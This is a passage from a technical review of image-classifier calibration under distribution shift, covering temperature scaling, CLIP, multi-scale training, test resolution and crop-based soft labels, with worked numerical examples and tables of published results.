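ECE can fall under shift even when confidence drops less than accuracy, if the model was underconfident on clean images. Suppose a model has confidence 0.76 and accuracy 0.86 on clean images, and both are 0.66 after a shift. The error disappears because confidence fell by only 10 percentage points while accuracy fell by 20.

An established model might start with confidence 0.86 and accuracy 0.82. If its confidence and accuracy fall by the same 10 and 20 points, they end at 0.76 and 0.62, and its error grows from 0.04 to 0.14. The signed gap rises by 0.10 in both models, which differ only in their starting points.

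The ImageNetV2 results suggest that this explains much of the contrast. If the established models were overconfident throughout, their signed gaps rose by 0.016 to 0.051. If the newer models were initially underconfident in every bin, their gaps rose by at least 0.022 to 0.037, and by more if any of them became overconfident. These ranges overlap, so on this mild shift the newer models' confidence tracked their accuracy about as poorly as the established models' did.

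Hekler and colleagues also found that, across their shifted sets, the newer models moved less towards overconfidence than the established ones. Measuring how much the signed gap changes from clean to shifted images would separate this advantage from the effect of the models' starting points on clean images, which comparing ECEs cannot do.

### When temperature scaling makes the error worse

Temperature scaling corrects a model's underconfidence on clean images by raising its confidence, but that underconfidence was also offsetting the overconfidence caused by distribution shift.

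The table extends the first example to a more severe shift. Its values are based on ten classes, equal confidence for all images in the same row, and the remaining probability spread evenly over the other classes. Under these assumptions, a temperature of 0.83 makes confidence match accuracy on the clean images.

| Images | Accuracy | Confidence | Signed gap | Confidence after scaling | Signed gap after scaling |
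|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.86 | 0.76 | −0.10 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Moderate shift | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.77 | +0.11 |
| Severe shift | 0.46 | 0.56 | +0.10 | 0.67 | +0.21 |

Temperature scaling removes the calibration error on clean images but increases it by 11 points under either shift. For an overconfident model, the fitted temperature lowers confidence, so scaling usually reduces the error on shifted images too, but not enough to remove it.

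Compared with no correction, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at corruption severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5. Ensemble temperature scaling, isotonic regression and splines also worsened its calibration at these severities, and the corrections raised its ECE even on ImageNetV2. They lowered the ECE of ResNet and ViT on both ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, though less on ImageNet-A.

ConvNeXt's results are harder to interpret. Post-hoc calibration helped on ImageNetV2 but raised ECE on ImageNet-A, even though Hekler and colleagues describe the uncorrected model as still underconfident there. The uncorrected model's ECE on ImageNet-A was only slightly below its clean value of 0.094. If it had been underconfident by that much in every bin, a correction that raised its confidence should have helped. It was probably underconfident in some bins and overconfident in others, and the signed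 gap in each bin would show whether this was the case.

Even under severe shift, the newer models had lower ECEs after correction than the established ones. But someone who fits a temperature on clean images cannot tell from those images whether it will help under shift. For the newer models as a group, temperature scaling helped on clean images and at severities 1 and 2, but the benefit shrank as the corruption grew worse.

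### Architecture, pretraining, augmentation and soft labels

Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture was a major cause of the differences between families, because size and pretraining could not fully explain them and the two best families did not use convolutions. The models of 2025 do not fit a simple division by architecture. ConvNeXt, which is convolutional, and BEiT, a transformer, are both underconfident on clean images, while the convolutional ResNet and the transformer Swin both become more overconfident under shift.

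A larger comparison, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı et al., 2025), also found little difference between convolutional networks and transformers. It evaluated 326 public models on clean ImageNet images and measured calibration error as √(ECE × ACE), where ACE is the classwise adaptive calibration error. This gives much smaller values than ECE alone. The average was 0.0048 for 46 convolutional networks and 0.0046 for 46 transformers of similar size, a difference that was not statistically significant.

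Evidence conflicts on how the amount of pretraining data affects calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the ECE of a 50-layer model was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. For a larger model, it was 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236, with no steady trend. They also varied the number of images while keeping the number of training steps fixed, and again found no significant effect. Longer pretraining made the models more accurate but worse calibrated.

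Hesse and colleagues instead found that models trained on ImageNet-21k had much lower errors than versions trained only on ImageNet-1k. By their measure, the error fell from 0.0048 to 0.0026 for convolutional networks and from 0.0046 to 0.0027 for transformers. They compared public models, whose training may have differed in other ways. The BiT experiment controls for these differences better but covers only one kind of network.

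Among the six models of Hekler and colleagues, the most informative comparison is between ViT and BEiT. Both are transformers of the same nominal size that split images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and both were pretrained on the large ImageNet collection. Only BEiT is in the underconfident group, so neither attention nor the size of the pretraining collection is enough to explain underconfidence. But BEiT differs from ViT in its pretraining task and other training details, so the comparison does not identify the cause.

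Data augmentation alters the training images, which could reduce confidence by making them harder to fit. Hesse and colleagues tested three training recipes that combine stronger augmentation, a multi-label loss and newer optimisers. The average error was 0.0044 with standard training, 0.0030 with the recipe that ran for 600 passes through the data, 0.0026 with the one that ran for 300 and 0.0048 with the one that ran for 100. Each recipe changes several things at once, so the test cannot isolate the effect of augmentation.

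The same test shows that measurements on clean images guarantee little about performance on corrupted ones. Hesse and colleagues report that the models trained for 600 passes kept only 6% of their clean accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 50% under standard training. Their accuracy on corrupted images was about 5%, so to stay calibrated there, their confidence would also have had to fall to about 5%.

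Soft labels can cause underconfidence more directly. Label smoothing, for example, replaces the target probability of 1 for the true class with a lower value and divides the rest among all the classes. With a smoothing of 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the target is 0.9001, and raising the network's confidence above that no longer lowers the training loss. A network that gives a group of test images a confidence of 0.90 but classifies 95% of them correctly is underconfident by 5 percentage points. Mixing several training images also softens the labels. This mechanism is plausible for the newer models, but Hekler and colleagues did not retrain any of them with hard labels to test it.

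Hekler and colleagues say that they did not separate these causes. Their six models differ in several of these factors at once, and no two share a design. They lean towards training as the explanation for robustness under shift, partly because the newer models lost their unusual pattern after transfer to medical images. A proper test would change one factor at a time and retrain the network after each change. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reports training 420 models, some from scratch and some from pretrained foundation models, but mainly to compare correction methods.

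### Self-supervised models

Self-supervised pretraining methods such as SimCLR, BEiT and EVA use images without labels. The resulting network must still be trained on labelled images before it can classify images. Researchers can either fine-tune the whole network or freeze it and train only a new last layer, called a linear probe.

The choice seems to affect calibration on clean images. Hesse and colleagues compared both kinds of model with supervised counterparts. The two rows use different sets of models, so figures are comparable only within a row.

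| Use of self-supervised model | Accuracy, supervised | Accuracy, self-supervised | Error, supervised | Error, self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.0047 | 0.0029 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.0034 | 0.0045 |

Linear probes had a somewhat lower calibration error than fine-tuned models but were less accurate. The difference in calibration was significant only at the 10% level for linear probes and was not significant for fine-tuning. A linear probe can still be accurate, as with DINOv2, a self-supervised transformer. One version reached an accuracy of 0.85 with a calibration error of 0.0011, about a third of the 0.0034 of an ordinary supervised ViT.

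One possible reason is that a linear probe has far fewer weights to adjust, so it cannot fit the training images as closely and gains less from enlarging its logits. The higher error after fine-tuning agrees with the results for BEiT and EVA, but Hesse and colleagues did not report whether the models were overconfident or underconfident. They also measured only accuracy, not calibration, on shifted images, so the advantage of linear probes may not hold there.

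In the 2021 comparison, SimCLR had a higher ECE after temperature scaling than supervised ResNets of similar accuracy. Self-supervised pretraining methods differ greatly, so we can infer little about a model's calibration just from knowing that it was pretrained this way.

### CLIP without further training

CLIP and similar vision-language models learn from image-text pairs. CLIP compares an image with each class's text, such as "a photo of a dog", by cosine similarity. It then multiplies the similarities by a fixed number, usually 100 according to Huang and colleagues, to get the logits.

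The scale that multiplies the similarities before the softmax strongly affects confidence. Suppose that, among 1,000 classes, the best match has a similarity of 0.30, the second best 0.28 and all the others 0.20. With a scale of 100, the confidence is 0.85. Without scaling, it is 0.0011, barely above the 0.001 of a uniform guess.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes this problem for CLIP and the related model SigLIP, whose raw similarities give nearly uniform probabilities. It chooses a temperature that brings these probabilities close to those of an ordinary classifier on the same test images. The method needs no labels, but it matches confidence to a classifier that, as the paper acknowledges, typically becomes somewhat overconfident under shift.

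Published results on zero-shot calibration seem to disagree sharply. Minderer and colleagues found CLIP well calibrated, but Hesse and colleagues report an average error of 0.0337 for 24 vision-language models, compared with 0.0044 for the corresponding standard models. Since classwise errors cannot exceed 0.002 with 1,000 classes, an average error of 0.0337 implies an average ECE of at least 0.0337² / 0.002 = 0.57. The vision-language models had an average accuracy of 0.74, and a model with that accuracy that is overconfident in every bin cannot have an ECE above 0.26. Many of them must therefore have been extremely underconfident.

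Scaling the similarities by too small a factor before converting them to probabilities would produce such a result. If that is the cause, a suitable temperature would remove most of the error. The original CLIP-L/14 had a much lower error of 0.0110 in the same comparison. Training data may also matter. Hesse and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tu and colleagues in which CLIP models trained on other datasets were less well calibrated than the original.

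### CLIP after fine-tuning or adaptation

Users often adapt CLIP to a task with a few labelled images. In prompt tuning, they replace the fixed text for each class with learned vectors and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Researchers then usually test the tuned model on both the classes used for tuning, called base classes, and novel classes. They include the names of the novel classes among the possible answers, so the model can still classify those images correctly.

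*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that prompt-tuned models were underconfident on base classes, where the margin between the two highest-scoring classes was too small, and overconfident on novel classes, where it was too large.

*Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) traces the loss of calibration to a mismatch between how much tuning changes the logits and how much it changes accuracy. Suppose zero-shot CLIP has confidence and accuracy of 0.65 on both base and novel classes. If tuning raises accuracy on base classes to 0.80 but confidence only to 0.72, the model becomes underconfident on them. If it also raises confidence on novel classes to 0.70 without changing accuracy, the model becomes overconfident there, and a single temperature cannot correct both errors.

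Test-time adaptation adjusts CLIP on the test images, without labels. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) examines five such methods, with ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch as its shifted sets. It proposes a correction that moves the adapted model's mean predictive entropy back towards that of zero-shot CLIP. With a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, the correction gave the lowest ECE, averaged over the four sets, for each adaptation method in the comparison. It relies on zero-shot CLIP being reasonably calibrated on the new images.

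## Training at several image resolutions

Most image classifiers train on images of a single size, often 224 by 224 pixels. Varying the size during training shows the network the same objects at different scales, and smaller images take less computation to process. Nunez and colleagues claim that networks trained this way are also better calibrated. Their 2023 experiments show higher accuracy on shifted images but provide much less evidence of better calibration.

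### Four ways to choose the image size

A network learns in steps. At each step it processes a batch of images and updates its weights once. Nunez and colleagues compared four procedures for choosing the batch:

- The single-scale sampler, the usual default, gives every batch B images of H by W pixels.
- The fixed-batch multi-scale sampler draws a new resolution Hₜ × Wₜ from a list at each step and keeps B images in the batch.
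- The variable-batch multi-scale sampler also draws a resolution, but sets the number of images to Bₜ = B·HW / (HₜWₜ), so that every batch has about the same number of pixels.
- The growing sampler works like the variable-batch one but starts with smaller images and enlarges them as training proceeds.

A reference batch of 256 images at 224 × 224 has 12.8 million pixels. For the same number of pixels, a step at 128 × 128, the smallest size in the ResNet experiments, uses 256 × 224² / 128² = 784 images, and a step at 320 × 320, the largest size, uses about 125. Each GPU draws its own resolution, so one update on a four-GPU machine can combine four image sizes.

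The growing sampler multiplies every resolution on the list by a factor that rises from 0.75 to 1 over the first half of training. The ResNets therefore train at sizes of 96 to 240 pixels at the start and 128 to 320 pixels from the halfway point on. The sampler's reference batch is 512 images at 160 × 160, so a step at 96 × 96 uses about 1,420 images.

The number of images in each training step depends on the reference batch B as well as the list of image sizes. *CVNets* (2022), which describes the software library behind these experiments, defines B at the largest resolution instead of an intermediate one. If B is 256 images at 320 × 320, a step at 128 × 128 would use 1,600 images. Two networks could therefore see the same range of resolutions but differ greatly in batch size and number of updates.

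### Accuracy and training cost

The main experiments trained a 101-layer ResNet on ImageNet. The table gives updates and computation relative to the single-scale sampler, and accuracy in per cent. The ImageNetV2 column uses the "matched frequency" version of that dataset, the hardest of the three.

| Sampler | Updates | Computation | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
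| Single-scale | 1.00 | 1.00 | 81.31 | 16.05 | 39.77 | 68.75 |
| Fixed-batch | 1.00 | 1.15 | 81.01 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Variable-batch | 0.77 | 0.77 | 81.66 | 17.91 | 41.61 | 69.86 |
| Growing | 0.66 | 0.70 | 81.53 | 19.17 | 41.57 | 70.05 |

The variable-batch sampler reduces computation because its batches contain more images on average. If the seven sizes from 128 to 320 in steps of 32 are equally likely, the average batch has 338 images instead of 256. One pass through the data then needs 76% as many updates, close to the reported 77%. Each update processes about the same number of pixels, so computation falls by about the same proportion. Training time falls less, to 92% for the variable-batch sampler and 84% for the growing one.

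The gains are larger on shifted images than on clean ones, and all are positive, but they are small compared with the accuracy lost to the shift. The growing sampler adds 3.1 points on ImageNet-A, where the network still misclassifies four images in five. Part of that difficulty comes from the use of two ResNet-50s to select the images, but this affects all three ResNet-101s similarly.

Three things change at once between the single-scale and variable-batch samplers: the range of resolutions, the batch size and the number of updates. The fixed-batch sampler changes only the first, so it is the natural control. Nunez and colleagues dropped it after the accuracy comparisons because it needed more than twice the memory. Its clean accuracy on other networks is nevertheless informative:

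| Network | Single-scale | Fixed-batch | Variable-batch | Growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 81.31 | 81.01 | 81.66 | 81.53 |
| ResNet-50 | 79.43 | 80.01 | 80.03 | 80.25 |
| SE-ResNet-50 | 80.24 | 80.64 | 80.71 | 80.56 |
| RegNetY-16GF | 79.64 | 80.52 | 80.96 | 80.64 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 81.20 | out of memory | 81.47 | 81.86 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 79.76 | not reported | 80.12 | 78.44 |
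| Swin-S (transformer) | 82.93 | not reported | 82.35 | 81.78 |

Varying the resolution alone gives 0.58 points of the variable-batch sampler's 0.60-point gain on ResNet-50, and most of the gain on SE-ResNet-50 and RegNetY. It gives none of the gain on ResNet-101, the network used in the calibration and shift experiments.

Random variation between training runs is one reason to treat such differences with caution. Over three runs of ResNet-101 on four GPUs, mean accuracy was 81.03% with the single-scale sampler and 81.79% with the variable-batch sampler, with standard deviations of 0.32 and 0.09 points. On one GPU, the single-scale sampler did better, at 80.15% compared with 79.01%. Nunez and colleagues suggest that learning benefits from combining several image sizes in one update, which a single GPU cannot do. The one-GPU runs also used 150 passes through the data instead of 600, so training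 length could explain some of the reversal.

The two transformers gained less or lost accuracy. The growing sampler lowered accuracy by 1.3 points for ViT-B and 1.2 for Swin-S. Nunez and colleagues suspect that the smallest early images harm how the network learns to represent patches. An image of 96 × 96 pixels has 36 patches of 16 × 16, compared with 196 at the usual size. They report accuracy and compute for both transformers, but no calibration error or entropy skewness.

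### The evidence for better calibration

Nunez and colleagues plot a lower ECE for ResNet-101 trained with multi-scale samplers than with the single-scale sampler, but they don't state the values or the test set in the text. They most likely measured ECE on the standard ImageNet validation images, which they used to compute entropy. They report only accuracy on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNetV2. Their experiments therefore do not show that multi-scale training improves calibration under distribution shift, although their abstract lists better calibration and robustness to shift together.

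A network that is more accurate on shifted images can still be more overconfident. Suppose the networks trained with the single-scale and growing samplers both had a mean confidence of 0.50 on ImageNet-A. The signed gap would be 0.34 for the first and 0.31 for the second. If the growing sampler also raised mean confidence to 0.55, its network's gap would be 0.36, which is larger than the single-scale network's.

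*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) measured RMS calibration error on ImageNet-A for networks of different sizes and designs. The same error could be computed for the ResNet-101s from their logits on the shifted images, without new training.

Even on clean images, the size of the improvement is uncertain. Nunez and colleagues observe that single-scale and multi-scale networks finish training with similar levels of confidence. If mean confidence were exactly equal, the variable-batch sampler's extra 0.35 points of accuracy would reduce overconfidence by only 0.35 points. A larger drop in ECE would require a better match between confidence and accuracy within the bins, or a difference in mean confidence of a few points, which would be easy to miss in a plot of entropies.

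The advantage of variable-batch training in clean accuracy also depends on the baseline. The networks in the main accuracy table used neither dropout before the classifier nor stochastic depth, two techniques that randomly disable parts of a network during training to limit overfitting. With both techniques at a rate of 0.2, the single-scale ResNet-101 reached 81.81%, above either variable-batch result in that table. The best variable-batch network, with a stochastic depth rate of 0.1, reached 81.91%. Tuning therefore shrinks the advantage from 0.35 to 0.10 percentage points.

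Nunez and colleagues take this as evidence that multi-scale sampling is a form of regularisation, which limits overfitting. They also found that multi-scale networks lost less accuracy under strong weight decay. Their reading is reasonable and suggests a plausible route to better calibration, since Guo and colleagues had found that weaker weight decay was associated with higher calibration error. If Nunez and colleagues are right, though, a well-regularised single-scale network might be equally well calibrated. A fair test would tune both kinds of network before comparing them, and include the fixed-batch sampler to separate the effects of resolution and batch size.

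The network is also an older design. Some newer models are underconfident on clean photographs, so a sampler that lowers confidence would increase their calibration error. An unsigned ECE does not show whether multi-scale training raises or lowers confidence.

### Entropy skewness and exploration of the weights

Nunez and colleagues also tracked the skewness of predictive entropy over the validation images. With the multi-scale samplers, the skewness varied more from one pass to the next and gradually moved towards large positive values. They infer that multi-scale training explores more of the possible weights and so reaches "more robust minima", meaning solutions that still perform well after small changes.

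The measurement does not support that inference well, because skewness describes a network's outputs, and a small change in the weights can alter it greatly. For example, five two-class images whose logits differ by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 6 have entropies with a skewness of −0.8. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by four multiplies every difference by four and raises the skewness to 1.3. This change moves the network along a straight line in weight space and leaves every predicted class the same.

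Batch normalisation, which ResNets use, is a simpler possible cause of the larger fluctuations. It keeps running averages of activation statistics, and those statistics can depend on image size. If the last steps before a measurement used small images, the averages would differ from those after a run of large images. The validation outputs could then fluctuate even if the weights moved no further than usual. Nunez and colleagues reported results for the latest weights, without averaging them over recent steps, so nothing smoothed out such variation.

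Distances between saved copies of the weights would measure exploration more directly. Adding small random changes to the final weights and recording how fast the loss rises would test the second half of the claim. Wider exploration could explain the better accuracy on shifted images, but so could regularisation or a better match between training and test sizes.

### Objects look larger in training than at test

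Training and test images can differ in scale even when both are 224 × 224 pixels. In *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019), Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues traced this difference to the random resized crop, the standard training augmentation. It cuts out a random region covering 8% to 100% of the image and resizes it to 224 × 224. The usual test procedure instead shrinks the whole image until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then takes the central 224 × 224.

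Consider a dog 100 pixels wide in a photograph of 500 × 500. If the training crop is a region of 250 × 250 around it, resizing that region to 224 × 224 makes the dog 90 pixels wide. In the test procedure the dog is only 51 pixels wide. For a square image and a square crop, the ratio of the two sizes is

size at test / size in training = σ · K_image / K_train

where σ is the side of the training crop as a fraction of the image's side, K_image is the size to which the test procedure resizes the image, and K_train is the training resolution. Here it is 0.5 × 256 / 224 = 0.57. Averaged over the random crops, the ratio is about 0.80, so the same object typically looks about a fifth smaller at test.

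Testing at a higher resolution makes up for this. Touvron and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 at 224 pixels and tested it at other sizes:

| Test resolution | Accuracy (%) | Difference from 224 pixels (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 29.4 | −47.6 |
| 128 | 65.4 | −11.6 |
| 224 | 77.0 | 0 |
| 256 | 78.0 | +1.0 |
| 288 | 78.4 | +1.4 |
| 320 | 78.3 | +1.3 |
| 384 | 77.7 | +0.7 |
| 448 | 76.6 | −0.4 |

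Accuracy peaks at a test resolution of 288 pixels, close to the 280 that would cancel a ratio of 0.80. The training resolution is therefore not the best test resolution, even though it appears to be the only one without a shift.

This is another explanation for part of the gain from multi-scale sampling. In a 224-pixel test image, objects appear at roughly the sizes they would have in 180-pixel training crops. Single-scale training at 224 pixels includes some objects this small because its crops vary, but a sampler that also uses 128 or 160 pixels includes more of them. *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) reports a related pattern in networks trained at several resolutions in parallel. Accuracy tended to rise at the higher resolutions and fall at the lowest, for which there were no smaller training images. Both effects weakened when the experimenters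 reduced the mismatch between training and test sizes.

All of these methods assume that an object's class does not depend on its size in the image. This assumption is usually safe for photographs, where size depends mainly on distance, but not for microscope images, where size can distinguish one type of cell from another.

### Confidence at other test resolutions

Changing the image resolution affects a classifier's confidence as well as its accuracy, partly because the network averages its features before the last layer. A ResNet-50 turns a 224 × 224 image into a 7 × 7 grid of features and averages each feature over the 49 positions. At 64 × 64 the grid is 2 × 2, so each average covers four positions and varies more. Touvron and colleagues found that between 224 × 224 and 64 × 64, the share of averaged features equal to zero rose from 0.5% to 29.8%, and the share above 2 rose from 1.2%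 to 11.9%. At 448 × 448 the features were less spread out than at 224 × 224.

The last layer computes the logits from these averages with weights fitted to the spread at 224 pixels. Suppose an image has logits (4, 2, 0) at that size and confidence 0.87. If a lower resolution increased the differences between the logits by half, confidence would rise to 0.95. If a higher resolution reduced them by a quarter, it would fall to 0.79. The network would then become overconfident on small images, where accuracy is low, and tend towards underconfidence at 288 pixels, where accuracy is highest. But small images also lack detail, which may weaken the evidence for every class and lower confidence. Touvron and colleagues measured features and accuracy, so their results do not show which effect is stronger.

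*Problem-dependent attention and effort in neural networks with applications to image resolution* (2022) measured the confidence of several older convolutional networks on test images at reduced resolutions. Confidence fell with each reduction, but the networks still tended to be overconfident, giving high probabilities to many images in groups where accuracy was low. At the most extreme reductions, confidence no longer helped identify which predictions were more likely to be right. Confidence also falls too little when ResNets classify blurred photographs, and for a similar reason, since blurring and reducing the resolution both remove fine detail.

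One remedy is to adapt the network to the new size. Touvron and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layers of the ResNet-50, including the batch normalisation before the average pooling, and reached 79.8% accuracy at a test resolution of 320. They did not measure calibration, but fine-tuning changes the scale of the logits, so any temperature fitted beforehand would need refitting. Even without fine-tuning, a temperature fitted at 224 pixels corrects the logits only at that size.

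#### Attention spread over more patches

Higher resolutions cause a different problem for vision transformers, which have no fixed grid average to disturb. A transformer cuts the image into patches, and its attention layers take weighted averages of information from them. The weights come from a softmax over scores, so they always sum to one. In *Spread Too Thin*, Bruce (2026) studied the effects of adding patches without retraining the network.

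Suppose an image has one important patch and 196 equally unimportant ones, and the important patch's attention score is higher than each of the others by ln 196, or 5.28. The important patch then receives half the attention. An image four times as wide and four times as high has sixteen times as many unimportant patches. If the scores stay the same, the important patch's share drops to 1/17, or about 6%. Multiplying all scores by the logarithm of the new patch count divided by the logarithm of the old one, about 1.53 here, restores the share to one half. This is equivalent to a temperature of 0.66 inside the attention layers. Unlike temperature scaling of the final logits, it can change the predicted class.

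Bruce tested 11 public ImageNet transformers with sixteen times as many patches per image as in training. In one test he enlarged the usual crops, which adds patches but no detail. The accuracy of DeiT-S, a small transformer, fell from 79.9% to 31.3%, and rescaling the scores raised it to 53.2%. Rescaling helped 10 of the 11 models in this test, but it typically recovered only about a quarter of the loss, and no model regained its original accuracy. The idealised calculation assumes that the important patch starts with half the attention, which is often not true of trained networks. A network that concentrates its attention more strongly needs a smaller multiplier, which may be why rescaling lowered one model's accuracy.

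Enlarging an image can therefore be a severe distribution shift on its own, even though a person would see the same picture. Bruce's main results are accuracies, so they do not show how far confidence fell. A more even average over patches might make the final features less distinctive and lower confidence, but measurements would be needed to tell whether confidence fell as much as DeiT-S's accuracy, which dropped 49 points.

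### Transformers built for several resolutions

Some transformers vary the number of patches during training, much as multi-scale samplers do for convolutional networks. FlexiViT (Beyer and colleagues, 2023) draws a new patch size at each step, and smaller patches mean more patches per image. *Patch n' Pack* (Dehghani, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduces NaViT, which instead varies the image's resolution and keeps its proportions. NaViT packs patches from several images into one sequence and prevents patches from different images from attending to each other.

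With the same amount of computation, NaViT trained at varied resolutions matched or exceeded versions trained at a single resolution, even when tested at that resolution. As with the variable-batch sampler, using smaller images allows training on more examples with the same computation. Dehghani and colleagues consider these additional examples the main reason for NaViT's advantage over an ordinary transformer, so here too the models differ in the number of training examples as well as in resolution.

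They also measured calibration directly at several resolutions after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The range from 128 to 1,024 patches, each 16 × 16 pixels, corresponds to square images about 181 to 512 pixels wide.

| Patches per image | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 640 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.045 |

An eightfold change in the number of patches alters the ECE by at most 0.003, without post-hoc calibration. This is better evidence that calibration is stable across image sizes than anything in the ResNet-101 experiments, but it covers only clean ImageNet images. Dehghani and colleagues did not run the same test on a transformer trained at one resolution, so the table does not show how much of the stability comes from training at several resolutions.

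The test was also fairly easy. In a separate measurement, reducing images to 256 patches lowered NaViT's accuracy by at most 0.3 points, and reducing them to 128 lowered it by about one point. When accuracy hardly changes, confidence needs to change very little for the model to stay calibrated. A harder test would reduce images to sizes at which the network starts to fail.

These networks used a sigmoid loss, so they estimate the probability of each of the 1,000 classes separately, and the probabilities need not sum to one. The top probability can therefore fall close to zero when an image fits no class, which a softmax does not allow. This means the ECE of 0.046 is not directly comparable with the values for softmax classifiers, although comparisons between image sizes remain valid.

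Dehghani and colleagues report only accuracy on shifted images, but their results show that image preparation can strongly affect how large a shift appears. In their largest comparison on ImageNet-A, an ordinary transformer reached 60.4% when they cropped the centre of each image and 47.3% when they squeezed the whole image into a square. NaViT, which keeps the proportions, reached 68.9% and 65.5%. Many ImageNet-A photographs are unusually wide or tall, so squeezing distorts them and cropping can remove the object. Squeezing instead of cropping lowered the ordinary transformer's accuracy by 13 points, and a calibration error measured on ImageNet-A would also include any effect of this choice on confidence.

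More recent work still reports mostly accuracy. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) compares its own model, VECA, with versions of the self-supervised transformers DINOv2 and DINOv3 at image sizes from about 256 to 768 pixels. Each of the ten models varied in ImageNet accuracy by no more than 1.5 points across the range, much less than the losses Bruce measured. But the experiment kept each pretrained network frozen and trained a separate linear classifier for every resolution. This training could fit each classifier's logits to the features at its own resolution, whereas a classifier in use is not retrained when it receives images of a new size.

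## Training on crops and selected patches of one image

Multi-scale samplers change the size of a training image. Random resized crop also changes which part of the image the network receives, but it keeps the whole image's label, which can be wrong for the part that remains.

### How random resized crop works

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, describe the procedure for an image of width W and height H:

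1. Draw an area fraction s uniformly, by default between 0.08 and 1.
2. Draw an aspect ratio r, usually between 3/4 and 4/3, uniformly on a logarithmic scale.
3. Cut out a rectangle of width √(sWHr) and height √(sWH/r) at a random position in the image.
4. Resize the rectangle to a fixed size, usually 224 × 224 pixels.

For a 500 × 400 pixel image with s = 0.2 and r = 4/3, the crop is 231 × 173 pixels. Resizing it to 224 × 224 shrinks the width by 3% and stretches the height by 29%, so a ball becomes an upright oval. At the smallest default area, an object's share of the crop can be 12.5 times its share of the full image.

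Cropping improves accuracy despite these distortions. A ResNet-18 reached 70.1% accuracy on clean ImageNet with random resized crops and 63.5% without augmentation. Shifting the image by up to 30% of its width and height, without changing its scale, gave 69.1%, so most of the benefit comes from varying the object's position. When Bouchacourt and colleagues used mostly small crops, averaging about 16% of the image's area, accuracy fell to 63.7%, almost the same as without augmentation. They attribute the drop to the difference in object size between training and test images, but small crops also miss the object more often, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

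### When the crop misses the object

In *Re-labeling ImageNet*, Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021) drew 100 random crops from each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They estimate that 8% of crops do not overlap the labelled object. Only 23.5% had an intersection-over-union above 50%, meaning that the area shared by the crop and the object's bounding box was more than half of the total area they covered. The second figure overstates the problem, because a crop from the middle of a large elephant contains only elephant but may have an intersection-over-union of just 30%.

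Suppose a photograph labelled "sheep" yields a crop that shows only grass. The target probability of "sheep" is still 1, so the network lowers its loss by raising that probability for grass. Over many crops, cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the label frequencies among similar crops. If 60% of grass crops come from pictures of sheep and 40% from pictures of cows, the best prediction is 0.6 for "sheep" and 0.4 for "cow", which is calibrated for grass crops.

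Wrong labels from cropping therefore need not cause overconfidence, but they can in two ways. A large network may memorise this particular field and give "sheep" a probability close to 1. Even the calibrated 0.6 is right only if sheep and cows appear on grass in the same proportions as in the training data. In a photograph of a dog in a field, the grass still adds to the logit for "sheep".

A classifier trained on single patches can be well calibrated even when many of the patches are uninformative. De Coninck, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Mitigating Bias Using Model-Agnostic Data Attribution*, trained ResNet-18s to predict attributes such as age from one 32 × 32 patch of a 128 × 128 face photograph. On validation patches, confidence closely matched accuracy without post-hoc calibration. They suggest that patches with too little information to classify kept the networks from overfitting.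 Label smoothing during training may also have helped, and they measured calibration only on patches from the same dataset.

### Labels that change with the crop

Yun and colleagues correct the labels instead of avoiding bad crops. A strong classifier first scores every class at each position of a 15 × 15 grid over the image. They then pool the scores inside each random crop and apply softmax to get its target probabilities. When a crop lies outside the object's box, the largest target probability averages less than 0.6, compared with 1 under the original label. *MEAL V2* (2020) has the same aim but takes each crop's target from a pretrained teacher network.

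With the corrected labels, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 77.5% to 78.9% on clean images and from 4.9% to 7.1% on ImageNet-A, but only from 27.9% to 28.1% on ImageNet-C. The largest gain, from 25.9% to 34.6%, was on a test that places objects against deliberately misleading backgrounds. This pattern fits the idea that training on object-free crops makes a network rely on backgrounds, although accuracy alone does not show how confident the network was in its remaining errors.

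Liu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification*, use a simpler rule that needs no second classifier. They lower the target probability p of the labelled class according to the visible share v of the image:

p = 1 − (1 − 1/n)(1 − v)²

where n is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, the target is 0.96 when 80% of the image is visible, 0.75 at 50% and 0.36 at 20%. The curve imitates a study of human vision in which people still recognised objects well with about half of the object hidden, then rapidly got worse.

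Liu and colleagues measured calibration on clean images and on a shifted dataset, ImageNetV2. The table gives their ResNet-50 results in per cent. RandAugment applies randomly chosen changes such as rotation and altered contrast.

| Training | Accuracy, ImageNet | ECE, ImageNet | Accuracy, ImageNetV2 | ECE, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard crops | 77.4 | 5.11 | 65.0 | 9.91 |
| Standard crops and RandAugment | 78.0 | 4.09 | 65.8 | 8.84 |
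| Soft crops | 78.3 | 3.17 | 66.7 | 3.24 |
| Soft crops and RandAugment | 78.7 | 2.78 | 67.6 | 3.18 |
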